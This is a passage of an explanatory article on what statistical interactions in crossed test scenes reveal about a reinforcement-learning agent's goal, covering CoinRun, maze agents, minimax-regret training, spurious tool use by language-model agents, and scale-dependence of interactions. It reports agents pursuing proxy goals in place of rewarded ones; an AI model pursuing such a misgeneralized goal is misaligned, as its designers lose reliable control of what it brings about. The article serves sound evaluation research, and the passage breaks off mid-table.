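# What an interaction between two crossed features implies about a reinforcement-learning agent's goal

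## Crossed tests and the four readings of an interaction

Reinforcement learning uses reward to train a computer program, called an agent. The agent acts in an environment such as a maze, a video game or a web browser, and a training algorithm adjusts it so that it more often does whatever earned reward. A trained agent often does very well in the situations it practised on, but what it does elsewhere depends on what it has learned to pursue. Testers can't tell what that is from a high score, because two agents can earn the same score while pursuing different things. They therefore build scenes that separate things that always went together during training, and record where the agent goes.

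A crossed test is a set of scenes that combines every level of one feature with every level of another. For example, the agent might meet a yellow object in a corner, a yellow object elsewhere, a red object in a corner and a red object elsewhere. The results are easy to interpret if colour matters and position does not, or if each adds a fixed amount. If the effect of colour depends on position, statisticians call this an interaction. Several quite different processes can produce the same four results. The agent may want yellow objects in corners, which is the natural explanation, but it takes further experiments to tell this apart from the others.

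### Agent, policy and reward

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the basic loop. At each step the agent receives an observation, updates an internal state, and feeds that state to its policy, the rule that picks the next action. The environment responds with a new observation. A reward function R(s, a) gives a number for taking action a in state s, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total,

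V(s₀) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ],

where s₀ is the starting state and the average E runs over everything that chance and the policy might do. In most current agents the policy is a neural network, and learning consists of many small changes to its weights.

Reward drives those changes, but the trained network need not contain any description of the reward. Training produces a function from observations to actions. An agent's goal here means what its behaviour tends to bring about across varied situations. The word describes only behaviour, not inner experience.

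Suppose that every training level rewards the agent for reaching a yellow object, which is always in the top right corner. A policy that heads for yellow and a policy that heads for the corner take the same routes and collect the same reward on every level, so more training of the same kind does not help to distinguish them. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call it goal-environment ambiguity when the same policies are optimal for both objectives under every condition available in training. They prove that if the two objectives diverge badly somewhere outside training, a training procedure that may return any fully capable agent may return one that pursues the wrong objective there.

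"May return any" is a strong assumption, because real training procedures produce some results more readily than others. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained maze agents to reach an object of one colour and one shape, and found that shape usually carried over to new objects more strongly than colour. An earlier maze experiment by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite. Their agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, and when offered a yellow gem and a red line, it went to the gem in 89% of 102 counted runs. The network and the algorithm determine which feature the agent follows, and nobody could have predicted which one from the reward function alone.

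### CoinRun and goal misgeneralization

The historical case comes from CoinRun, a platform game that generates a new level for each attempt. The agent starts on the left, must get past enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for touching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, Langosco and colleagues put the coin at the right end, next to a wall. After training, they moved it to random places. The agent still ran and jumped competently, but it generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

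This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than what its designers rewarded. An agent that gets stuck or runs into an enemy shows a failure of capability instead. The moved coin is still the standard example, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses it to explain how misaligned goals can arise.

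The coin probably kept some influence on the agent. Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent blind to the coin would miss it, and the trained agent missed it less often. They also tested whether the agent was moving right or heading for the wall, since the end of the level is both the far right and a wall. When they made the wall permeable, the agent went straight through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it got that far. This ruled out "move to the wall", which had fitted every earlier observation as well as "move right" had.

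In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels did much to prevent the problem. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows that a small percentage is not always enough. The paper contrasts a true goal, such as reaching the cheese, with a proxy goal, such as reaching the corner where the cheese usually lies. It calls a level distinguishing if some policy that is perfect for the proxy falls short on the true goal. If a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, and the total reward on any level lies between 0 and 1, a policy that pursues the proxy on every level loses at most α in reward on average. Training never reaches the exact optimum but stops within a small distance ε of it, so if α is no larger than ε, training can stop at that policy.

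Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose minimax-regret training as a remedy. Regret is the gap between the best achievable return on a level and the return the agent got. A second program selects the levels where regret is largest, and the agent learns to reduce its regret on them. If the agent heads for the corner wherever the cheese is, the program soon selects levels where the cheese is somewhere else. The researchers prove that any policy within ε of the optimum for this objective is also within ε of the best possible return on the levels it encounters after training.

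The experiments are more mixed than the theorem. Across three small grid-world games, ordinary training on random levels misgeneralized until about 10% of levels were distinguishing in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. Regret-based methods usually avoided this even when distinguishing levels were much rarer. The best of them, which had access to the exact regret, worked at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But when regret was estimated from the agent's own experience, the same method did worse than ordinary training in a game about keys and chests. A method that only replays levels it has already drawn also can't help if it never draws a distinguishing level.

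The ambiguity also arises outside mazes. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language-model agents on 500 factual questions, which benefit from web search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from running code. In one training run, every factual question carried a label that looked like a web-index reference but had no bearing on whether a search was useful. When the researchers later attached this label to school mathematics problems, the search rate rose from 0.9% to 40.1%. Code-like labels on the mathematics problems had hardly any corresponding effect on code use. Yang and colleagues link this difference to how much the agents improved during training, which was a lot on the factual questions and very little on the mathematics. On their account, an agent seems to associate a cue with a tool only once it can use the tool well. If they are right, the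 ambiguity does not fade as agents become more competent.

### Main effects and the interaction contrast

The following example is a constructed one, with numbers picked for easy arithmetic and not measured on any agent. An agent has trained on levels where the rewarded object was always yellow and always in the corner. Each test scene contains a test object and a comparison object, the second object in the scene, against which the tester measures the agent's choice. The comparison object here is grey and always stands in the same spot. An episode ends when the agent reaches either object or runs out of time. These are the shares of episodes in which the agent reaches the test object:

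| Test object | In the corner | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 90% | 35% |
| Red | 30% | 25% |

The main effect of a feature is the change in the outcome when that feature changes, averaged over the levels of the other feature. Going from red to yellow adds 60 points in the corner and 10 points elsewhere, so the main effect of colour is 35 points. Moving the object into the corner adds 55 points if it is yellow and 5 if it is red, so the main effect of position is 30 points. Both averages are correct, but neither is much use, because no change of colour in the table moves the rate by close to 35 points.

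The interaction contrast measures how far the two features depart from simple addition. Write p for a reach rate, followed by two digits for colour and position, with 1 for the level seen in training and 0 for the other. Yellow in the corner is then p11, yellow elsewhere p10, red in the corner p01 and red elsewhere p00. VanderWeele and Knol (2018), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, start from the effect of both features together, p11 − p00, and subtract the effect of each alone:

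(p11 − p00) − [(p10 − p00) + (p01 − p00)] = p11 − p10 − p01 + p00.

In the example, the contrast is 0.90 − 0.35 − 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.50. If the effects of colour and position were additive, the agent would have reached the yellow object in the corner 40% of the time, which is the 25% baseline plus 10 points for yellow and 5 for the corner. The table shows 90%, and the contrast is the 50-point difference.

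The contrast can also be negative. Kowall, Stang and Rathmann (2025), in *Interaction and Effect Modification in Clinical and Epidemiological Studies*, use a fictitious disease with a risk of 4% at baseline, 8% with one risk factor and 12% with the other. If the two effects add, people with both factors have a risk of 16%. An actual risk of 20% gives a contrast of +4 points, and 13% gives −3. Kowall and colleagues also warn that whether there is an interaction depends on the scale, so an interaction in percentage points may disappear when the risks are compared as ratios.

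CoinRun provides a real example of a crossed test with no visible interaction. Alongside the policy, the training algorithm fits a critic network that estimates how much reward is still to come. Langosco and colleagues fed the critic 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level than earlier on, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. The test therefore showed a large main effect of place, none of the coin, and no sign that the effect of either depended on the other. This result is fairly easy to interpret, unlike the table of reach rates above.

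### Four agents, one table

If the agent has a **conjunctive goal**, meaning that it values yellow-in-the-corner as such, the obvious reading is correct. Yellow alone is worth 10 points of reach rate to the agent, the corner alone is worth 5, and the combination is worth a further 50 beyond the sum of the two.

**The agent may seek yellow only under a condition that the corner happens to meet.** Suppose the condition is that the object has walls on two sides. When it holds, the agent reaches yellow objects 90% of the time and red ones 30%. Otherwise, the agent ignores colour and reaches either kind 24% of the time. Every corner meets the condition, and so do, say, one in six other positions, such as bends in a corridor. Away from corners, the agent then reaches yellow objects at a rate of (1/6) × 0.90 + (5/6) × 0.24 = 0.35 and red ones at (1/6) × 0.30 + (5/6) × 0.24 = 0.25. This agent responds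 to the walls rather than to the corner itself, so moving the walls would change where it prefers yellow.

**An agent may seek yellow everywhere but reliably attach the colour to the right object only in the corner.** When the test object is in the corner, the agent always identifies the yellow object correctly and reaches it 90% of the time. Elsewhere, the network detects yellow in the scene but assigns it to the grey comparison object two times in three. The agent then heads for the grey object and reaches the yellow one only 7.5% of the time. When the network assigns the colour correctly, the agent reaches the yellow object 90% of the time, as in the corner, so the average outside the corner is (0.90 + 0.075 + 0.075) / 3 = 0.35. When the test object is red, there is no yellow to misplace, and the rate stays near the baseline, at 25% outside the corner and 30% in it, because the corner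 is slightly easier to reach. The goal in this case is simple, and the interaction comes from perception.

**The agent may be drawn to the corner and averse to red.** Yellow is neutral for this agent. If nothing in the corner repels it, the pull takes it there in 90% of scenes, so it reaches a yellow object there 90% of the time. If the object there is red, the aversion keeps the agent away in two thirds of those scenes, and the rate falls to 30%. Elsewhere there is no pull, and the agent reaches a yellow object 35% of the time. In 25% of scenes the object blocks a narrow passage and the agent runs into it whatever its colour. The aversion can therefore remove only the other 10 points, which leaves 25% for red.

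A tester who has only the table cannot tell which of these four agents produced it. A million more episodes per cell would not help, because they would only shrink the error bars around the same four numbers, and all four agents would produce exactly those numbers. The list is also incomplete, since an interaction can come from an agent whose goal concerns only one feature, or from the choice of scale alone.

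Epidemiologists have faced the same problem. VanderWeele and Knol describe two genetic variants, each of which stops the body from making a particular protein, and a disease that occurs only in people who have neither protein. The data would show a perfect interaction, with the disease caused by both variants together and never by one alone. Yet the two proteins cannot be interacting in the body, because neither is there. On the general question of which mechanism lies behind a statistical pattern, they write, "We cannot tell from the data alone."

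The agents behave differently in scenes outside the table. If a blue object is in the corner, for instance, the agent with an aversion to red should reach it about 90% of the time, while the agent that values yellow-in-the-corner should treat it much as it treats a red one.

### Why the comparison object has to stay fixed

None of this is worth attempting if the crossed test can't detect an interaction, and one natural design can't. It pairs each test object with its opposite on both features. In one scene the agent chooses between a yellow object in the corner and a red one elsewhere, and in another between a yellow object elsewhere and a red one in the corner. The design looks fair, and even efficient, because the objects in each scene differ in both features at once.

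But count the scenes. The tester wanted four cells and has built only two situations. Yellow-in-the-corner and red-elsewhere are the two objects of a single scene, call it A, so p11 and p00 both come from A. The other two cells, p10 and p01, both come from the other scene, B. Regroup the contrast accordingly:

p11 − p10 − p01 + p00 = (p11 + p00) − (p10 + p01).

An episode ends when the agent reaches its first object, so p11 + p00 is the share of episodes in A in which the agent reaches any object, and p10 + p01 is the same share for B. The contrast is therefore the difference between these two shares. If the agent reaches an object in 95% of episodes in A and 60% in B, the contrast is 0.35, whether the agent always goes for the yellow object, always goes for the red one, or chooses between them at random.

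If the agent must choose, because the tester discards unfinished episodes or the scene permits no other ending, then both shares equal 1 and the contrast is zero for every possible goal. The maze test with the yellow gem and the red line was half of such a design. Its counted runs split 89% to 11%, which is good evidence that colour outweighed shape for that agent. Adding the other half, a yellow line against a red gem, would have given information about the strength of the two features, but the contrast would still have been zero.

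Statisticians who design paired comparisons know a more general form of this result. Suppose each feature is scored +1 at its trained level and −1 at the other, and an object's value is b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₁₂x₁x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the scores for colour and position and b₁₂ is the interaction. If the two objects in a scene differ in both features, their scores have opposite signs but the product x₁x₂ is the same for both. The interaction term therefore cancels out of the difference in value, which determines the choice. *Optimal Designs for Second-Order Interactions in Paired Comparison Experiments with Binary Attributes* (Nyarko and Schwabe, 2018) gives formulas for the information in each kind of pair. With two features, a pair that differs in both carries 4 units of information about each main effect and none about the interaction. A pair that differs in one feature carries, on average, 2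 units about each main effect and 4 about the interaction. Using only pairs that differ in both features is therefore the best design for main effects and the worst for interactions, which may be why it is easy to adopt without noticing.

Two imaginary agents illustrate the loss. One assigns a value of 1 to yellow-in-the-corner and 0 to everything else. The other adds half a point for yellow and half a point for the corner. For both agents, the gap in value between the two objects is 1 in scene A and 0 in scene B, so they behave identically when forced to choose in every scene the tester has built. If the tester instead pairs each test object with the same grey object, the additive agent favors yellow-elsewhere more than red-elsewhere, while the other treats them alike.

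This is why the constructed example uses a grey object with the same look and position in all four cells. The table could not have come from opposite pairings, because the two rates in a pairing cannot sum to more than 1, and 0.90 + 0.25 does. The tester should also count the episodes in which the agent reaches neither object, because otherwise an agent that stops trying looks the same as one with no consistent preference.

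Brown and Young collected data of this kind by testing 298 trained agents on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, which cross four colours with six shapes. Each pair had 100 episodes, and "neither reached" counted as an outcome. A reader can fix any one of the 24 objects as the comparison, read off four reach rates against it, and repeat with a different one. At the rates in the constructed table, 100 episodes per cell would give the contrast of 0.50 a standard error of about 0.08. That is precise enough to detect a large interaction, but one of 0.10 would be hard to distinguish from noise.

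## Interactions created by the scale of measurement

Suppose the tester runs enough episodes to be certain that the contrast in the constructed table is 0.50. The tester uses the reach rates in that table as evidence of a hidden quantity, how strongly the agent tends towards an object, which this section calls the object's value to the agent. If equal steps in value produce unequal steps in the reach rate, the rates can show an interaction even if the values have none.

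*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) uses an everyday example that comes from the psychologist Geoffrey Loftus. On a trip of 100 km, driving at 50 km/h instead of 40 saves 30 minutes, while driving at 70 instead of 60 saves about 14. Both increases are 10 km/h, and nobody would look for a mechanism to explain why they save different amounts of time.

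### Loftus's argument

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, imagined a memory experiment in which people recall material after 5 or 20 seconds under two conditions, and recall drops further in the second condition. A researcher would probably report that the first condition gives better memory, that memory declines with time, and that forgetting is faster in the second condition. The first two conclusions are safe as long as the chance of a correct answer rises with the quality of the stored information, but the third also depends on the shape of that relationship. Loftus drew four rising curves that all fit the same four recall percentages. On two of them forgetting is faster in the second condition, on one it is equally fast in both, and on the last it is slower in the second.

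An interaction created by the scale of measurement is removable, meaning it disappears on some other scale that keeps the outcomes in the same order. Loftus showed that the only interactions that cannot be removed this way are crossovers, where the direction of one feature's effect depends on the other feature.

Knowing the general shape of the curve helps a little. If the curve flattens as it rises, each extra unit of value adds less to the rate. An effect that is larger at high rates, like the effect of colour in the constructed table, must then be larger in value too. But a rate that cannot go below 0% or above 100% probably follows an S-shaped curve, which gets steeper before it flattens. Loftus concluded that knowing the curve is S-shaped helps the tester no more than knowing only that it rises.

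Psychologists mostly ignored this problem. Wagenmakers and colleagues looked through 14 popular statistics textbooks and found no mention of removable interactions. They showed 100 students and faculty a plot of a removable interaction, with a claim about the underlying mental process, and only 4 spotted the problem. They also classified 4 of the 66 significant two-by-two interactions in one year of *Psychology and Aging* as nonremovable.

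### An additive agent on a logistic curve

The standard S-shaped curve is the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−v)), which turns any value v into a rate between 0 and 1. Take an agent with additive values, for which yellow adds 2 and the corner adds 2, with no bonus for the combination. Everything then depends on the baseline, the value of a red object elsewhere:

| Baseline | Neither feature | One feature | Both features | Interaction contrast |
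|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 4.7% | 26.9% | 73.1% | +0.24 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 50.0% | 88.1% | 0 |
| 0 | 50.0% | 88.1% | 98.2% | −0.28 |

From a baseline of −3, the first feature moves the agent along the shallow lower part of the curve and the second moves it along the steep middle, so the two together seem to do more than their sum. From a baseline of 0, the first feature moves the agent near the top of the curve, so the second can add very little. From a baseline of −2, the two steps are symmetric around the middle of the curve, so the interaction contrast is zero.

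All three rows could come from a single agent. In a choice between two objects, v is naturally the value of the test object minus the value of the comparison object, so a less attractive comparison object raises the baseline. Colour and position would therefore appear to reinforce each other when the comparison object is attractive and to substitute for each other when it is dull, and both results would replicate consistently.

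The cure seems obvious: undo the curve. The log-odds of a rate, ln(p/(1 − p)), are the inverse of the logistic function, and on that scale the contrast is zero in every row. Statisticians do much the same when they fit a logistic regression, which models the log-odds as a sum of a baseline, a coefficient for each feature and an interaction coefficient for the combination. But the interaction coefficient then answers a different question from the contrast in rates, and the two can even have opposite signs. Norton, Wang and Ai, in *Computing interaction effects and standard errors in logit and probit models*, write the interaction in probabilities as a double difference, where F is the logistic function, β₀ the baseline, β₁ and β₂ the two feature coefficients and β₁₂ the interaction coefficient:

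F(β₀ + β₁ + β₂ + β₁₂) − F(β₀ + β₁) − F(β₀ + β₂) + F(β₀).

With a baseline of −3, a coefficient of 2 for each feature and an interaction coefficient of −0.5, the rates are 4.7%, 26.9%, 26.9% and 62.2%, and their contrast is +0.13. The rates show a positive interaction because the logistic curve's bend outweighs the negative coefficient. Economists regularly misinterpreted such coefficients. Norton and colleagues cite a review of 13 economics journals that found 72 articles with interaction terms in such models, none of which interpreted the coefficient correctly.

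*Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, by Rohrer and Arslan, simulates a company that offers mentoring to stop employees from quitting. Mentoring lowers the quitting rate from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. The effect is larger on site in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4) but larger among remote workers in log-odds. The right scale depends on what the company wants to know. If it wants to prevent as many resignations as possible, it should use percentage points. Similarly, someone who needs to predict how often an agent will reach yellow objects in corners should use the rates as they stand. The contrast in rates becomes misleading when a tester treats it as a property of the agent's goal.

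### The constructed table on other scales

The four cells of the constructed table have log-odds of 2.20 for yellow in the corner, −0.62 for yellow elsewhere, −0.85 for red in the corner and −1.10 for red elsewhere. The contrast is 2.56, so the interaction is still present on this scale. An agent with additive values and a purely logistic curve could not have produced the table.

Replacing the four rates, from lowest to highest, with the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3 still removes the interaction without changing their order. Yellow then adds 2 in both positions and the corner adds 1 for both colours, so the contrast is 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0.

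A quite ordinary set-up can produce a curve that climbs from 25% to 35% over two units of value and then to 90% over one. Suppose that in a quarter of all scenes the agent starts so close to the test object that it runs into it whatever its colour and position. In the other three quarters, its choices follow the logistic curve, with a baseline of −6.4, to which yellow adds 4.5 and the corner adds 3.8. Rounded to whole percentages, the agent then reaches the object 25% of the time with neither feature, 30% with the corner alone, 35% with yellow alone and 90% with both. These rates match the constructed table, although the agent attaches no special value to yellow-in-the-corner. Log-odds fail to remove the interaction because they correct for a curve that starts at 0%, and this one starts at 25%.

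### Crossovers

Now change one cell of the table, so that the agent reaches yellow objects elsewhere 20% of the time instead of 35%. Yellow still beats red in the corner, by 90% to 30%, but elsewhere it loses, by 20% to 25%. A rescaling that keeps the order must keep both of these comparisons. The effect of colour therefore stays positive in the corner and negative elsewhere on every such scale, and a positive number cannot equal a negative one. Additive values are impossible, provided the reach rate always rises with value. (It has to rise strictly. As Rohrer and Arslan point out, a scale that gives every outcome the same number removes any interaction, along with everything else.)

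The crossover is easy to miss because it shows up in only one of the two ways to plot the altered table. The lines cross when position is on the horizontal axis, but not when colour is, because the corner helps objects of both colours, yellow ones by 70 points and red ones by 5. Testers therefore need to check both the effect of colour at each position and the effect of position for each colour.

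*Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) shows that the smallest of the three effects in a two-by-two table (two main effects and the interaction) is always uninterpretable. For a fair comparison, each effect is calculated by adding and subtracting all four cells. In the original table, colour gives 0.90 + 0.35 − 0.30 − 0.25 = 0.70, position gives 0.60 and the interaction gives 0.50. The interaction is the smallest, so it is removable. In the altered table, colour gives 0.55, position 0.75 and the interaction 0.65, so the interaction is not removable and the main effect of colour is now the doubtful one. This rule works because the interaction exceeds a main effect exactly when that feature helps in one setting and hurts in the other. *Discourse on measurement* (2025), by Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, applies the rule to experimental design and recommends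 choosing the levels of the features so that one of the main effects is the smallest.

If yellow and red have exactly equal rates outside the corner, at 25% each, then in theory no strictly increasing curve can remove the interaction either, because equal rates stay equal on any scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such cases borderline, because a test can fail to find a difference between two rates but can't show that they are exactly equal. Near 0% or 100%, even a large difference in value barely changes the rates, so an agent may seem indifferent there only because its rates are close to the limit.

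A larger test can expose an interaction even when nothing crosses over. Suppose a test uses three colours, p, q and r, and three positions, a, b and c. If the agent reaches r in b more often than q in c, and q in a more often than p in b, then with additive values it must also reach r in a more often than p in c, because q and b cancel when the first two inequalities are added. This condition is called double cancellation. Loftus gives a table in which all the rows have the same order, as do all the columns, so nothing crosses, but the last comparison is reversed, at 0.50 against 0.55. No rescaling makes that table additive. A full grid of four colours and six shapes, like the one on which Brown and Young tested their maze agents, contains 80 three-by-three blocks, each of which can be checked in this way.

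A crossover rules out a single additive value that always raises the reach rate as it increases, but it doesn't rule out the other explanations, so it still doesn't establish a conjunctive goal. An agent would also produce a crossover if some condition of the scene made it seek yellow in corners and avoid it elsewhere.

### Episodes that need both features

Epidemiologists have a test that avoids the choice of scale by asking about single cases. Are there people who fall ill if exposed to two causes together, but not if exposed to only one of them? For an agent, the question is whether there are episodes in which it would reach the object if it were yellow and in the corner, but not if it had only one of these features. VanderWeele and Robins (2006), in *A Theory of Sufficient Cause Interactions*, derived statistical tests for this. The condition is

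p11 − p10 − p01 > 0.

For any one episode, D11 is the outcome with both features present, 1 if the agent reaches the object and 0 if not. D10 and D01 are the outcomes the same episode would have had with yellow only and with the corner only. If no episode needed both features, D11 could be 1 only where D10 or D01 was also 1, so D11 would never exceed D10 + D01. The averages over all episodes would follow the same rule, so p11 would never exceed p10 + p01. If p11 does exceed that sum, some episodes need both features, and the excess is a lower bound on their share.

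In the constructed table the excess is 0.90 − 0.35 − 0.30 = 0.25, so in at least 25% of episodes the agent would have reached the object only with both features present. If a tester assumes that neither feature ever deters the agent, they can use the ordinary interaction contrast as the bound instead, which raises it to 50%. This assumption is strong, and an agent with an aversion to either feature could easily violate it.

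A stricter version requires episodes in which the agent would reach the object when both features are present, but not when either or both are absent. *Assessing Mechanistic Interaction Between Coinfecting Pathogens for Diarrheal Disease* (VanderWeele, 2012) gives the condition in terms of relative risks. In reach rates, the condition is p11 − p10 − p01 − p00 > 0. The constructed table gives exactly 0, so it just fails. The diarrhoea data pass easily, since rotavirus alone multiplied the risk by 2.63, the parasite *Giardia* alone by 1.13, and both together by 10.72.

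All this assumes that each case has a definite outcome under each combination. VanderWeele and Richardson (2012) state this assumption explicitly in *General theory for interactions in sufficient cause models with dichotomous exposures*, where they extend the tests to any number of causes. Nobody can check it for patients, but a tester can come close for a simulated agent by fixing all the random numbers in an episode and replaying it four times, once for each combination of features.

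Even if the tester does all this and finds many episodes that need both features, that does not show that the agent has a conjunctive goal. Suppose a balance has 3 kg in one pan. One 2 kg weight in the other pan does not tip it, but two do, so the outcome needs both weights even though weights simply add.

The additive agent from the first row of the logistic table works like the balance. Its values are −3 with neither feature, −1 with one and +1 with both. Suppose it reaches the object whenever its value plus a random disturbance is above zero. If the disturbance has a logistic distribution, the rates match those in the table, and the sufficient-cause condition gives 0.731 − 0.269 − 0.269 = 0.19, so the agent passes the test. In 46% of episodes, the disturbance falls between −1 and +1, and the agent reaches the object only if both features are present. The condition shows that an episode's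 outcome can depend on the two features jointly, but a threshold is enough to produce that dependence. A conjunctive goal also requires the combination to add more value than the two features add separately.

### For and against log-odds

Some scales are better justified than others, so a tester need not take every possible curve equally seriously. Domingue, Kanopka and colleagues (2022) argue in *Ubiquitous Bias and False Discovery Due to Model Misspecification* that analysing yes-or-no outcomes with a linear model of raw probabilities produces false interactions at a very high rate, especially when the probability of the outcome is far from 50%. They cite a study of genetic risk, trauma and depression. On the probability scale, genetic risk appeared to matter more for people exposed to trauma, but on the log-odds scale the lines for exposed and unexposed people were parallel.

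If an agent chooses by a logistic rule, as Brown and Young's maze agents appear to, the log of the ratio of its visits to the test object to its visits to the comparison object equals the difference between the two objects' values. The comparison object is the same in all four cells, so its value cancels out of the contrast, leaving exactly the interaction in value. When the agent sometimes reaches neither object, this log ratio is the right measure, and the log-odds of reaching the test object are only an approximation because they count reaching neither object together with reaching the comparison object.

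Wagenmakers and colleagues, by contrast, deny that any scale is privileged. A pattern that is additive in log-odds may not be additive in the rate at which a brain gathers evidence, or in the firing of the neurons that gather it, and each of these scales properly describes something.

Trained agents raise a further difficulty because they choose steps rather than objects. If an agent starts in the middle of a straight corridor, k steps from an object at each end, and moves towards the test object with probability q at every step, its log-odds of arriving there first are k × ln(q/(1 − q)). If yellow adds 0.5 to the log-odds of a single step, it adds 1.5 to the log-odds of arriving first when k is 3, and 3 when k is 6. So if the corner scenes happen to have longer walks, colour will seem to matter more in the corner, even when measured in log-odds.

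Log-odds are a sensible default, but the tester should confirm that the logistic rule fits the agent before inferring a goal from them. The constructed table shows what can go wrong without this check.

### Searching for a scale, and shifting the baseline

*Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (Costantino, Fonseca and colleagues, 2026) used the UK Biobank, a large collection of genetic and medical data, to test whether the effects of genes on 32 traits differ between men and women. Of 188 significant interactions with sex, 46% disappeared under at least one power transformation, which raises the trait to a fixed power or takes its logarithm. For height in centimetres, the interaction had a p-value of 2 × 10⁻²⁹, but on a logarithmic scale it was no longer significant (p = 0.09). A gene variant that makes people 1% taller adds more centimetres to a man's height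 than to a woman's because men are taller on average. The interactions for testosterone largely persisted on every scale tested, as one would expect of a hormone whose biology differs between the sexes.

The remaining 54% are not all nonremovable in Loftus's sense. Costantino and colleagues count an interaction as scale-independent if it stays significant on all the scales they considered, so the classification depends on which scales they included. In their simulations, the search could not remove a spurious interaction created by a logistic-type curve, because no power transformation undoes such a curve. The interaction in the constructed table likewise survives on percentages and log-odds but vanishes once the tester allows for a floor of 25%. Costantino and colleagues propose assuming that effects are additive on some scale and choosing the scale with the fewest interactions. That is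 a reasonable starting point for agents too, though it would hide a genuine conjunctive goal whenever the interaction was removable.

A tester can do something that geneticists can't, which is to shift the baseline at will by replacing the comparison object. Take two agents that both produce the constructed table. One has additive values and runs into the test object in a quarter of scenes. The other has a conjunctive goal and follows the logistic rule throughout. Replace the grey object with one worth 2 units less to the agent, and they come apart:

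| Test object | Both agents, grey comparison | Additive agent, new comparison | Conjunctive agent, new comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, corner | 90% | 99% | 99% |
| Yellow, elsewhere | 35% | 64% | 80% |
| Red, corner | 30% | 52% | 76% |
| Red, elsewhere | 25% | 26% | 71% |

The last row shows the clearest difference. The additive agent hardly ever chooses red objects outside the corner. It mostly bumps into them by accident, and making the alternative less attractive does not change that. The conjunctive agent finds them only slightly less attractive than the grey object, and picks them readily once the alternative gets worse. Another additive agent with a different curve might still imitate the conjunctive one, but that single curve would have to make both sets of four rates additive, and each further comparison object adds another set.

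## Interactions produced by a goal about a single feature

An interaction can remain under every plausible change of scale even if the agent's only goal is to reach yellow objects. Moving an object into a corner may shorten the path to it, reduce the number of routes to other places that cross its square, and make it more visible in the image that the network receives. Any of these changes can alter how strongly colour affects the reach rate, even if corners are not part of the agent's goal.

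### Distance

Most training algorithms give less weight to later rewards. Murphy defines the return as r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where each r is the reward at one step and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. A reward k steps away is therefore multiplied by γᵏ. The quantity 1 − γ can be interpreted as the probability that the episode ends at each step, in which case an agent with γ = 0.95 can expect about 20 more steps.

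Suppose an agent values a yellow object at 1 and a red one at 0.2, wherever they are. With γ = 0.95, the yellow object is worth 0.90 at a distance of 2 steps and the red one 0.18, a difference of 0.72. At 20 steps they are worth 0.36 and 0.07, a difference of 0.29. If the corner objects in a test are 2 steps from the agent's start and the others are 20 steps away, the difference in value between the colours will be about two and a half times as large in the corner as elsewhere.

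Distance alone can even produce the whole constructed table. Suppose a red object is worth 0.09, corner objects are 2 steps away and all others are 38 steps away, and the log-odds of reaching the test object are 3.7 times its discounted value, minus 1.15 to account for the grey comparison object. The agent then reaches the test object 90% of the time if it is yellow and in the corner, 35% if it is yellow and elsewhere, 30% if it is red and in the corner, and 25% if it is red and elsewhere. The interaction remains in log-odds because discounting shrinks the gap in value between the colours before the agent chooses.

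The size of the effect depends heavily on the discount factor, γ. Brown and Young trained their maze agents with a γ of 0.95, but Langosco and colleagues used 0.999. With 0.999, the colour difference in the first example falls only from 0.80 at 2 steps to 0.78 at 20. It is therefore useful to look up γ before the test, but it is only a rough guide. Although γ shapes training, an agent that trained with one object per level never had to choose between a near red object and a far yellow one, so training did not determine how it would make that trade-off.

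A trained agent can also ignore the return it loses by delaying. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it was rewarded for opening chests and each opening used up a key. They then tested it with twice as many keys as chests. The agent took a detour to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless and the detour lowered its discounted return.

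The control is to move the object while holding path length, the number of steps on the shortest route, fixed. Path length can differ greatly from straight-line distance, since an object just behind a wall may be 20 steps away. A simple search finds the shortest route in a grid maze, and the tester can then shift the agent's starting square until both the test object and the comparison object are equally far away in every cell of the table. If a yellow object is 2 steps away, the colour-only agent above reaches it 90% of the time wherever the object is, while an agent with a conjunctive goal would still favour the corner.

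Fixing the path length also removes the opposite bias, described earlier, in which each extra step gives colour another chance to influence the route. One bias makes colour matter less on long walks and the other makes it matter more, so a tester can't tell from the path lengths alone whether the contrast is too high or too low.

### Count

Suppose the tester crosses shape with number, using groups of one or three gems and one or three stars, and the agent can collect everything in a group before the episode ends. It gains 1 from each gem and nothing from a star, so three gems are worth 3, one gem is worth 1, and either group of stars is worth 0. The interaction contrast in value is 3 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 2. This interaction arises because the value of each object is multiplied by the number of objects. The agent's goal concerns only shape, so a tester who concluded that it has a special liking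 for groups of three gems would be mistaken.

Rescaling cannot remove this interaction, because one star and three stars have the same value while three gems are worth more than one. The interaction can even be a full crossover. If each star lowers the value by 0.1 because picking it up takes time, the values become 3 for three gems, 1 for one gem, −0.3 for three stars and −0.1 for one star, so a larger number makes gems better and stars worse.

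To find out whether the agent wants exactly three gems, the tester needs more than two numbers, and groups that mix the shapes. These are the values that three different agents would assign:

| Group | Collects gems | Wants exactly three gems | Wants three objects, including a gem |
|---|---|---|---|
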